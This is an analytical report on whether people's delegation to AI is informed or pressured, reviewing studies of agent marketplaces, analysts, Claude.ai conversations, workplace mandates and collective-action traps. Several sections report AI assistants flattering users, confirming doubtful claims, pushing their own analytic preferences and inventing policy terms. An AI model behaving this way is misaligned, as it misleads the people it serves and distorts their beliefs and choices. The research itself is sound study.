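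It would have been better to ask the sellers whether they accepted Haiku 4.5 as their agent, but the question would have informed only those who knew what difference the model makes. Before the experiment, nobody could have told them how many dollars using it would cost them. Anthropic found out by selling many of the same items several times with different agents. A company could now tell customers that people with the smaller model got about 13% less for the same goods, much as a lender states an interest rate. The company would have to get the figure from the kind of market in which the agent will trade.

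For the analysts, a general warning that agents have preferences might have done little, because they still wouldn't have known which preferences mattered for this study. Even an analyst who had just read it would have had to recognise that the agent's remark about yield per hectare was one side of an argument. Someone could write a specific warning after running the agent on the task many times, as the researchers did when they found that it made the same choices in 91% of runs. A company could publish such results for common kinds of analysis, but it can't test every question users might ask.

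The researchers suggest making the decision points visible during the work, and having agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. The experiment suggests that asking first might not help much. Among analysts who had already stated a view, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, and 94% stayed put when it agreed. A coin flip decided whether the agent agreed, so these analysts ended up on its side about 77% of the time, compared with 86% overall. People who form a view unprompted probably hold it more firmly than people an agent has just asked for one, so asking might help even less than this comparison suggests, though it would show analysts that they had changed their minds.

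Users can also tell the agent in advance what analysis they want. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an AI agent analysed the same medical figures with the harmful exposure labelled as a vaccine, as alcohol or just as "X", and the label affected the results. When the instructions stated exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the results for the vaccine moved closer to the others. Such instructions help users who already know which choice matters, but many of the analysts may not have had a view until the agent supplied one.

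Checking the finished work is a poor substitute for seeing the agent's choices, because a reviewer looking for errors won't flag a defensible choice. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents personas with opposing beliefs and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched those beliefs, yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts.

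Even a question that worked perfectly might not have reduced the number of people who delegate. The 50 participants with an agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of them made serious errors of method. The 11 without one took a median of 90 minutes, and 6 made such errors. Those 11 had less experience, so these figures don't show that the agent caused the difference, but they give an analyst little reason to stop using one. If he learned about the agent's preferences, he might choose the outcome measure himself and leave the code to the agent. He would then delegate one fewer decision but still be counted as someone who delegates.

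A seller who learned that she had the weaker model would be more likely to ask for the stronger one than to haggle over a bike herself. The fact would matter to her, but she would still be delegating, so she would not count toward the reversal rate.

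## Personal decisions handed to a chat assistant

The analysts and sellers gave their agents a defined job. People also bring AI assistants decisions about their own lives, where it is harder to distinguish asking for advice from handing over the decision. For example, a woman whose boyfriend has cancelled dinner for the third time might ask an assistant whether he is taking her for granted, then have it write the message telling him so. She knows she is talking to an AI and gets what she asked for, so her delegation looks like the willing, informed kind that the argument against checks relies on.

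For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched for exchanges like hers in about 1.5 million conversations held from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* notes that people as a whole could gradually lose influence whether or not AI leads individual users astray, so finding that few conversations do so would not refute the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

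### Three measures and four levels

Sharma and colleagues consider a conversation disempowering if it moves someone toward false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers measured the *potential* for each outcome.

The potential for distorted belief is high when the assistant confirms doubtful claims or sounds certain about things it can't know, for example by telling the woman that her boyfriend is definitely seeing someone else. The measure for value judgments covers questions of right and wrong that users leave to the assistant, such as whether he is a bad person or whether she deserves better. The measure for actions covers decisions and messages that involve her values, such as whether to leave him and how to tell him.

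Each conversation got a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. On the measure for actions, asking whether to send a message now or tomorrow is mild. Asking what to do and getting specific instructions is moderate if it happens repeatedly, typically at least three times in one conversation. A severe rating means the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life, or can hardly get through everyday activities without asking.

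The measure excludes purely technical work by design, so it leaves out a lot of delegation. If a student has the assistant write his science essay and submits it as his own, the rating is "none", but for an ethics essay it is "mild", because the subject involves values.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations that had little bearing on the question or in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233, about 7% of the total. To test the ratings, a person labelled 50 other conversations on the three measures and on four further scales, such as how vulnerable the user seemed. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was at most one level off 96% of the time. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

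Even a small error rate can distort the count of a rare event. Opus rated the potential for distorted belief as severe in roughly 1,100 conversations, which is 0.076% of all conversations and about 1% of those it rated. If it wrongly rated one conversation in a hundred as severe, mistakes alone could produce that number, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out that error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

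### How often it happened

The table combines figures from the paper with approximate ones from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Measure | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgments left to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
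| Value-laden actions left to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |

The overall rates are low partly because many people use Claude for other things. About 40% of conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential on any measure. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. It was about 5% each for health and for society and culture. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted belief if the same rate applied.

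In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. People may have been handing over more, they may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with an AI, or the mix of people who gave ratings may have changed.

### Potential, distortion and ignorance

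The 8% does not measure how much delegation is uninformed. Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls what a patient can be prescribed and shapes what he understands about his own health. The doctor could disempower him, but whether she does depends on whether she acts in his interest as he sees it. Similarly, a man who hates writing might have Claude draft every message to his family, read each one, and send it because it says what he wants to say. His conversation could get a moderate rating even though he fully understands the arrangement.

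The measure can also miss people who are uninformed. Someone might rely on an accurate, balanced answer about his pension while wrongly believing that a qualified adviser had reviewed it. The rating would be "none" because the assistant told him nothing false and made no decision for him.

A user can hold a distorted belief without being mistaken about the assistant. The woman could be wrong about her boyfriend and still have a good idea of how far to trust an AI's opinion of him. To be informed, she would have to know that the assistant has heard only her side and that assistants tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy was the most common source of potential for distorted belief in the study, and the most common subject was what other people think and feel. But nobody asked the users whether they knew about sycophancy, and in many of these cases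 whether the user was informed depends on that.

The last column of the table gives signs that distortion actually happened. For beliefs, these include a user adopting a false claim and acting on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. For actions, a typical sign is that a user sends a message Claude wrote and then regrets it. By a rough calculation, such signs appeared in about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, but only about a fiftieth of those with the same potential for distorted actions.

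Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound. If the woman sends the message and a terrible argument follows, she may never mention it to Claude. She might describe it in a new conversation, but the study examined each conversation by itself and so wouldn't connect the two. Or she might never realise anything had gone wrong. The screening step also discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential when the researchers tested it on another sample.

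False alarms could make the rates too high, and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples of actual distortion to test their detection method on. Even a lower bound on distortion would not be a lower bound on uninformed delegation, because a person can understand sycophancy, send the message anyway and regret it.

### Asking to be told

Most users in these conversations had asked for the scripts ("write this for me") and verdicts ("am I wrong?") they received, and they seldom objected to the answers. Anthropic attributes the loss of agency to "people voluntarily ceding it", and Zvi uses nearly the same phrase about society as a whole.

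This result follows partly from the rating rules. The rules required Opus to treat repeated questions like "what should I do?" as signs of delegation, and pushback as a sign that the user was still thinking for herself. Conversations with high ratings will therefore contain many requests and few objections, whatever people do in general. Still, these users did make the requests, so they probably knew they were handing something over. If they were uninformed, they more likely misjudged the value of the assistant's answer.

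Some users were in no state to judge the assistant's advice. Feinberg says that an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking makes a choice less voluntary, and about one conversation in 300 showed a user in severe difficulty, such as an acute crisis. Both the potential for distortion and signs of it were more common when users' difficulties were greater.

Other users recognized the problem but continued. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked the same question about their health or their relationship, although the answer stayed the same. Claude often told them that they were seeking reassurance, and many agreed and kept asking. In the formula's terms, Claude's comment was an accidental check that caught them, but they did not reverse. In another group, people said they had nobody else to talk to, and about half of them called their reliance on Claude a problem. They resemble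 people under pressure more than people who lack information, since someone with no friend or therapist may have no acceptable alternative.

These descriptions come from AI-written summaries of whole groups of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that such summaries did not always accurately reflect the conversations. The descriptions show that informed but unhappy reliance exists, but they don't measure how common it is.

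### Approval at the time

Claude.ai users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average on all three measures. Sharma and colleagues worry that people may like answers in the short term that harm them in the long term, but they allow that the ratings may instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, informing people would change little, because most would still want the assistant to decide.

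We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right. A thumbs up applies to a whole conversation, so the woman may be rewarding a quick, well-written message and not the verdict on her boyfriend. She also never saw an answer that suggested asking him why he kept cancelling, which she might have liked better or found annoying. People who click either button are also an unusual group, probably with unusually good or bad conversations to report.

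She also gives her approval before she knows how the message was received. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values received a well-below-average share of thumbs up. This is partly because the researchers used regret as one of those signs, and a person who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. The lower ratings are therefore weak evidence of how people usually feel after acting on Claude's advice.

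Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations above average. Most continued to hold those beliefs, so their approval afterwards was no better informed than before.

Ratings matter beyond the individual user because companies have long used human approval to train assistants. To see what such training might encourage, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program trained to score answers as people would, on 360 artificial prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering, so on these prompts, at least, training for approval would neither have greatly worsened the problem nor fixed it.

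### What regret can show

Some users who sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them on regretted it almost immediately. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which seem to show that they had not really chosen to send those messages.

Regret is a poor test of what a person knew when choosing, as with the man who comes to hate his phone contract. The woman may regret sending the message if her boyfriend leaves and be grateful for it if he apologises, but what she knew when she sent it is the same in both cases.

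What people say they regret reveals more than the fact that they regret it. "I should have listened to my own intuition" suggests that the woman had doubts at the time and set them aside, so she had given the choice some thought. If she had written "I didn't realise it would take anyone's side", she would have named a fact she didn't know. "It wasn't me" could mean several things. Perhaps she barely read the message before sending it, which would be inattention, or read it carefully and only later felt that it didn't sound like her.

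The absence of regret is even less informative. Someone who leaves her boyfriend because she wrongly believes he is cheating may feel relieved for the rest of her life. Counting regrets would miss her and everyone else who never discovers their mistake.

A better test would take place before anyone knows the outcome. A researcher could tell the woman that the assistant has heard only her account and might well have sided with her boyfriend if he had asked instead. If she still wants to send its message, her delegation is informed about that fact. If she decides to write to him herself, the fact has changed her choice. The researchers who studied Claude.ai could not run this test because they only analysed past conversations. They recommend interviewing users and following them across several sessions.

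### Beliefs picked up along the way

The woman may also take more from the conversation than she asked for. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a user who wants help wording a complaint to a romantic partner. The assistant supplies the wording but also remarks that the partner has been inconsiderate or immature, so she comes away with a judgment of him as well.

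Guingrich and colleagues define belief offloading as using an outside source, knowingly or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. Their definition has three conditions. The person must hold the belief at least partly because of how the AI presented it. She must then reason or act on it, for instance by starting an argument because she believes her partner doesn't respect her. The belief must also last, so that weeks later she still interprets what he does in the same way. Guingrich and colleagues formally require all three conditions, but say the first two may be enough in the early stages.

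They distinguish belief offloading from having an AI collect the arguments and then making up one's own mind. In belief offloading, the AI also supplies the judgment, sometimes because the person asked for a verdict and sometimes because the assistant's wording conveyed one. She may not notice, because the first condition concerns what caused the belief, not how it feels to her. Like the experts who were unaware of their agent's influence, she could sincerely say that she had reached her own conclusion.

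One such belief can influence many later decisions. If an assistant convinces a man that a certain newspaper is reliable, he may accept what the newspaper prints about taxes, vaccines and foreign wars without consulting the assistant again. The belief then works much like a standing permission, but one that he never granted and can't look up in his settings.

*Belief Offloading* contains no measurements, so it can't show how often this happens. Its first condition also seems to cover much of ordinary life, since people routinely adopt beliefs from friends who put things in a striking way. Guingrich and colleagues reply that testimony passes on a belief someone already holds, whereas an AI generates a new way of seeing the matter that the person would not have reached alone. But a perceptive friend can also offer a new way of seeing something. A stronger reason for concern, as with the analysts'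 agent, is that one assistant's tendencies affect many people at once.

### Asking people later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of those who had a 20-minute discussion with OpenAI's GPT-4o about matters such as their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The advice did not improve their well-being.

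Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and that the rate was lower, at 60%, for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. People may have thought harder when more was at stake, which would be a sign of informed choice. But high-stakes advice may also be harder to follow within two weeks, since leaving a job is harder than going for a walk every day. Some of the 75% may have already been planning to do what the AI suggested, in which case they did not delegate the decision.

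Some other evidence suggests that people don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons. But good reasons that cover only one side can still sway people, as they swayed the analysts.

In their own trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 paid volunteers discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot kept no information between sessions for one group, remembered earlier conversations for another, and had a profile based on a questionnaire for a third. In all three groups, people became slightly more receptive to its advice each day and felt closer to it. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

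Comfort with asking other people fell in the first two groups, but in the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. Every group used a chatbot, so the changes over the week may have had other causes, such as answering the same questions twice. Regret about sharing information and about decisions made during the study did not differ clearly between the groups. This suggests that personalising a chatbot has little effect on regret, but it doesn't show whether people regretted taking advice from an AI at all.

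If using the chatbot does cause the changes, the desire to defer that Sharma and colleagues mention may come partly from deferring, much as the AI in simulations by Mitelut and colleagues changed what its users wanted. Some people would also feel less able to turn to a friend instead.

An AI can also change the plans that people bring to it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial by Soh and colleagues in which students, and later a national online sample, spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked with a GPT-4o agent, while others did the same activities in an online journal. Those who talked to the agent became less committed to their career plans. A participant who had wanted to be a lawyer since childhood may have realised she never had a good reason for it, or she may have lost confidence in a plan that suited her. Either way, agreeing to think about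 her plans with an AI did not mean she had agreed to care less about them.

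## Workers who use AI because they must

Suppose an insurance company tells its staff to have an AI assistant draft every letter that accepts or rejects a claim. One claims handler knows that the assistant sometimes cites policy terms that don't exist. She would rather write the letters herself, but her manager counts how many AI drafts each person generates, and she needs the job. Her delegation is pressured because she understands what she is handing over and has no acceptable alternative.

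If she were asked on screen whether she understood the assistant and whether she wanted to use it, she would say that she understood it but didn't want to use it. She would still use it unless her employer accepted her refusal.

### How many workers have to use AI

Few workers say their employer formally requires them to use AI. In a survey for the business channel CNBC in the third quarter of 2026, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 6% worked at a company that required AI, 34% at one that made it optional and 5% at one that banned it. The other 55% said their employer had no official policy. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), based on 2,078 US workers, also puts the share who must use AI at 6%.

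Looser wording gives higher figures. In a survey of 918 employed adults by Omni Calculator (2026), 22% said their company provided official tools they were *expected* to use. In Howdy.com's *AI Productivity Statistics*, 51% of more than 1,000 professionals said their employer officially expected them to use AI, and another 24% said the expectation was unofficial. But Howdy.com surveyed only people who already used AI, which leaves out most of those whose employers don't care either way.

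Employers report AI requirements much more often than workers do. According to CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds*, 58% of 1,295 business leaders said their company required AI use. This includes 34% who said the requirement covered only certain positions, so many of their employees may be under no requirement. The other 24% said it covered every role, which is still four times the workers' figure. Some workers may not know their company's policy. The survey was also run by AIResumeBuilder.com, which sells an AI product, and the leaders who answered may run companies that are unusually keen on AI.

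Workers can also feel pressure to use AI even when no rule requires it. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers felt this pressure, more than any other group. In a report by the testing organisation ETS (2026), 60% of workers said they felt pressure to adopt AI tools before they felt ready, and 65% said they used AI mainly because they needed to stay competitive. Workers who aren't ready may be uninformed as well as pressured. Those who said they needed to stay competitive may have feared losing their jobs or hoped for a promotion, and only the fear of losing a job reflects a lack of acceptable alternatives.

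Not everyone who is required to use AI objects to it. Resume Now asked workers how they would feel if their employer made them use AI every day. A third said they would feel positive and 38% neutral, while 20% would feel that AI was being forced on them and 9% would consider leaving. The workers were guessing about a hypothetical rule, but their answers suggest that counting everyone under a mandate would overstate how many delegate unwillingly.

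### Output that nobody checks

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran the largest survey of whether workers check AI output. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it*). Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work. It also reports that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI.

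The 66% is a share of people, so it doesn't show how often they use AI output unchecked. In the Australian results, where the figure was 57%, University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) describe these workers as having "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". That includes both a worker who did so once, for a staff lunch invitation, and one who does so for every rejected claim. Some of these workers also know the risk and accept it. In a 2026 survey of 112,000 people by the software company Culture Amp, 86% of those using AI said they understood its risks at work, according to ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now is admit*.

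When workers don't check what AI produces, their colleagues may have to fix it. Founder Reports found that 45% of workers had fixed or redone a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI. At companies that required AI, the figure was 73%. People there may use AI more carelessly because they have to use it, or there may be more AI-written work to fix.

Pressure can also make people inattentive. If the claims handler has to send 20 letters a day, she might read every draft and correct the invented terms. If her manager raises the target to 40 because the assistant is fast, she might skim most drafts and miss some of the invented terms. She knows she is skimming, but she no longer knows what is in a particular letter. A warning that drafts can contain errors wouldn't help, because she already knows that and doesn't have time to look for them.

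### A company that set out to double its output

Similarly, in June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its developers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

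The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Little changed when the email went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. They don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request got larger. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They warn that counting pull requests doesn't show how much the added code was worth.

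Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The share that AI reviewers looked at rose from about 19% to about 84%.

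The developers had thus delegated much of the writing, and the company much of the checking. The typical reviewer went on commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment, as one would expect from people who had run out of time, though a reviewer who approves silently may have read the change closely and had nothing to add. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so no human reviewer made any decision on them.

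He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes developers had to undo did not rise, though this measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet. So we can say that people knew less about the code they were releasing, but not that the lost reviews did much harm.

We can learn little about consent from the study, because it relied on logs, which record when each developer started using AI and how heavily, but not why. Some had adopted an AI coding tool months before the email, presumably because they wanted to. Many more started afterwards, but Claude Code arrived at about the same time, so they may have been responding to the target, the new tool or both. The email set a target for output but did not require anyone to use AI, and developers chose when to start and how much to use it. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, went further and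 dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

Of the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 never used either of the company's two main AI tools. This suggests that developers could refuse, though not necessarily comfortably. Some of the 113 may have left before the tools arrived, since the study begins more than a year before the first usage records. Finding out how many developers were under pressure would require asking them whether they would keep using AI if the company dropped the target.

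### Ten firms with the same choice

The person who sets such a target may also be under pressure. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis argue that competition forces firms to delegate to AI, and a small example shows how this can happen even when everyone understands the situation.

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to hand their pricing to AI. A firm that does so gains $3 million a year, but it also costs each of the ten firms, itself included, $1 million a year, perhaps because the AI systems set off price wars. The table shows how one firm fares.

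| Other firms that delegate | Result if this firm delegates | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 − 6 = −3 | −5 |
| 9 | 3 − 10 = −7 | −9 |

In every row, the firm is better off by 2 if it delegates. So all ten delegate, and each ends up at −7 instead of the 0 it would have had if none had delegated. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Showing the table to all ten managers would not change their decisions. Each would see that they would end up at −7 if they all delegated, but would still do better by delegating than by being the only one to hold out. In a voluntariness check, all ten could honestly say that they understood and wanted to go ahead, even though they would all prefer that nobody delegated.

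An agreement could help them even though information can't, and it wouldn't have to include everyone. If four firms agree not to delegate and the other six delegate, the four end up at −6, which is better than −7. But the six end up at −3, so every firm would rather be one of the six. The four would need a contract or a law to keep them from delegating.

The example depends on its numbers. If a firm gained only 0.5 by delegating but believed it gained 3, delegating would leave it 0.5 worse off whatever the others did, and learning the correct figure would give it a good reason to stop. Information can therefore matter when firms overestimate their own gain, as some buyers of new technology surely do. Customers may also gain from the firms' losses if the price wars make goods cheaper, and an agreement among the firms to prevent price wars would then look like a cartel.

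### Products people use and wish nobody had

People use some products they would rather nobody had. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with US college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked each student how much money he would want for deactivating his account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A computer would draw the actual payment at random, so students had no reason to exaggerate. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users $47.

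Next, the students considered a larger study at their university. If the researchers recruited two thirds of the students, they might pay all participants to deactivate their accounts. If the other participants were asked to deactivate too, TikTok users wanted only $39 to do so, and Instagram users $37. Finally, the researchers asked what it would be worth to have every participant's account deactivated at once, including the student's own. The average TikTok user was willing to *pay* $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6.

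By this measure, the platform's existence left 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users worse off. Yet 92% and 86% of the same users wanted to be paid to leave on their own. So at least 52% of the TikTok users and 32% of the Instagram users must have been in both groups, using a product they wished didn't exist. Their most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which are useful whether or not a person's friends use them. In every version of that experiment, students on average wanted to keep the apps.

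Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who were willing. The exact percentages may not hold for all students, but the pattern also appears among those who refused.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI. In its two main experiments, 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. They gave a price for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. A few parents, picked at random, received either the subscription or money, depending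 on their answers.

In ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), parents would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. This implies they would have paid roughly $18 even if few others used it, so keeping up with other children explains a good part of the demand but not most of it. In a further experiment, telling parents that AI use was more common did not make them think the product was better, which suggests they were not simply taking other families' choices as a recommendation.

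The first experiment, with 993 US parents, also tested the effect of information. All the parents read that AI helps with writing while students use it. About half also read about a trial in which students who had practised with AI scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. These parents came to believe, on average, that unrestricted AI use damages thinking skills, while the others continued to believe that it helps. The two groups would still pay almost exactly the same for the subscription, but 57% of the parents who had read about the trial would have preferred that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

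In terms of the formula, the information caught many parents but reversed hardly any. The ten-firm example predicts this, but there are other possible explanations. Parents may think their own children are too sensible to let AI do their thinking. They could also say they preferred a ban without giving up any money, whereas the subscription involved real money. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment without the sentence about AI's benefits, the warning lowered demand somewhat more, but the effect was still fairly small. About half of the people who began the main experiments failed a question about how the payment worked and had to drop out, so the results describe parents who follow instructions unusually well.

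### Workers who need no prompting

Employers' requirements can't explain most use of AI at work. In SurveyMonkey's poll, 63% of workers used AI at work at least occasionally, and 6% worked where it was required. Even if all of that 6% used it, nine in ten users worked where it wasn't required. Many had a reason to use it anyway, since 68% of users said it had saved them time.

Some workers use AI before their employers adopt it. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup asked 23,717 US employees about AI (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Half used it in their job at least a few times a year, but 41% said their organisation had integrated it. So at least 9% of respondents used AI without saying that their organisation had integrated it.

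Other workers hide their use of AI, as 57% of employees said they did in the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, according to IT-Online. A claims handler at another insurer might secretly have an AI assistant draft her letters so that she can finish by three o'clock. Nobody has ordered her to use it, and she may be hiding it because her manager would give her more letters if he knew. Like developers who choose automatic approval to save themselves trouble, she seems to delegate because she likes the result.

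But hidden use can also be a response to pressure. If her colleagues all secretly use an assistant, the normal number of letters per day rises, and she has to use one too to keep up. Nobody has ordered her to, and her manager may not know why everyone is working faster. She is in much the same position as one of the ten firms.

Some workers avoid AI while appearing to use it. In Omni Calculator's survey, 26% admitted avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team, most often out of pride in their own work. Howdy.com found that, among professionals who say they use AI, 16% sometimes only pretend to. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees also lie about how much AI has helped them. If employers have to rely on workers' own reports, their records may overstate how much delegation a mandate produces.

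A pollster could use the method of the TikTok experiment to separate willing users from pressured ones. He would ask workers whether they would stop using AI if no one else did, and then whether they would want everyone in their line of work to stop at the same time. The handler who likes her free afternoons would say no to both questions, while the one who is only keeping pace would refuse to stop alone but might gladly stop if all her colleagues did.

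### People who never delegated

Sometimes the people affected by a delegation have no part in it. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It was much simpler than modern AI. As Information Age explains, it divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their earnings each fortnight, and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what they had reported. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The system would spread his $26,000 over the whole year and calculate that he had earned $1,000 in every fortnight he was out of work. He would then have to prove that he didn't owe the money, a burden that LSJ notes the scheme had shifted onto recipients. About 526,000 people received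 debt notices. A Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports. A voluntariness check would have covered only whether the officials who ordered the scheme understood it and wanted it, because the people who received the notices had never delegated anything.

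## Experiments that add a warning, a question or a required choice

The claims handler who needs her job would keep using the assistant however well anyone explained it to her. People who are free to refuse might act on an explanation, and researchers have tested several ways of giving them one. Most of these trials measure whether people accept an AI's answer after seeing it, and few let people decide whether to delegate a task to AI.

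Two of the best-documented checks are on US pensions and iPhone privacy rather than AI, so they are only analogies. They show how people's choices change when a company changes a default or asks a question.

### Pension plans with and without a default

A 401(k) is a US retirement account that people pay into through their employer, who often adds money. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a health-care and insurance company that on 1 April 1998 stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its 401(k) and began enrolling them unless they opted out. By default, the company put 3% of each new employee's salary into a low-risk fund. Participation among new staff more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

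Many of them kept the default 3% rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. This was often a poor choice, because after a year's service the company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee paid in, up to 6% of salary. Someone earning $40,000 who stayed at 3% therefore missed $600 a year in company contributions. Madrian and Shea think some people never got round to changing the default and others took it as the company's advice.

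A company can also do without a default and make everyone choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a financial company that did this by accident. Until November 1997, it gave new staff 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k). Ignoring the form carried no penalty, but it came in a packet with legally required forms, and only about 5% of new staff failed to return it. The company then moved enrolment to a telephone line and dropped the form, so new staff stayed out unless they called.

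Enrolment soon after hiring was 28 percentage points higher with the form than with the telephone line. So about 28 of every 100 new employees would join if asked but would otherwise stay out, at least at first. The comparison was not randomised, and the company made other changes at the same time, such as letting people borrow from their accounts. Carroll and colleagues believe those changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the 28-point estimate is too low. They could not separate the effect of requiring a choice from that of replacing paper with a telephone.

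The form mostly led employees to decide sooner. Three months after being hired, employees who had to choose were saving at rates that others took up to 30 months to reach.

### A required choice can raise or lower the total

Carroll and colleagues note that automatic enrolment can raise participation by more than 50 percentage points compared with requiring employees to sign up. Suppose 40 of 100 new employees would sign up without prompting. About 68 would join if they had to choose, and at least 90 if the company enrolled them automatically. Requiring a choice would therefore add 28 participants at a company where employees have to sign up, but remove at least 22 at a company that enrols everyone. The 22 is only a rough guess, because the 28-point and 50-point increases come from different companies.

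If the same holds for AI, a required choice will reduce delegation mainly where delegation is the default, as it now is with Claude Code's auto mode. Where an assistant is off by default, asking people whether they want it may increase delegation, because some would like it but have never got round to switching it on.

In the example, removing 22 of 90 people cuts enrolment by about 24%. That figure is the product of all three fractions in the formula, and payroll records don't show each one separately. The 95% who returned the form had to answer, but some may have ticked a box without thinking about retirement, so the catch rate could be far below 95%.

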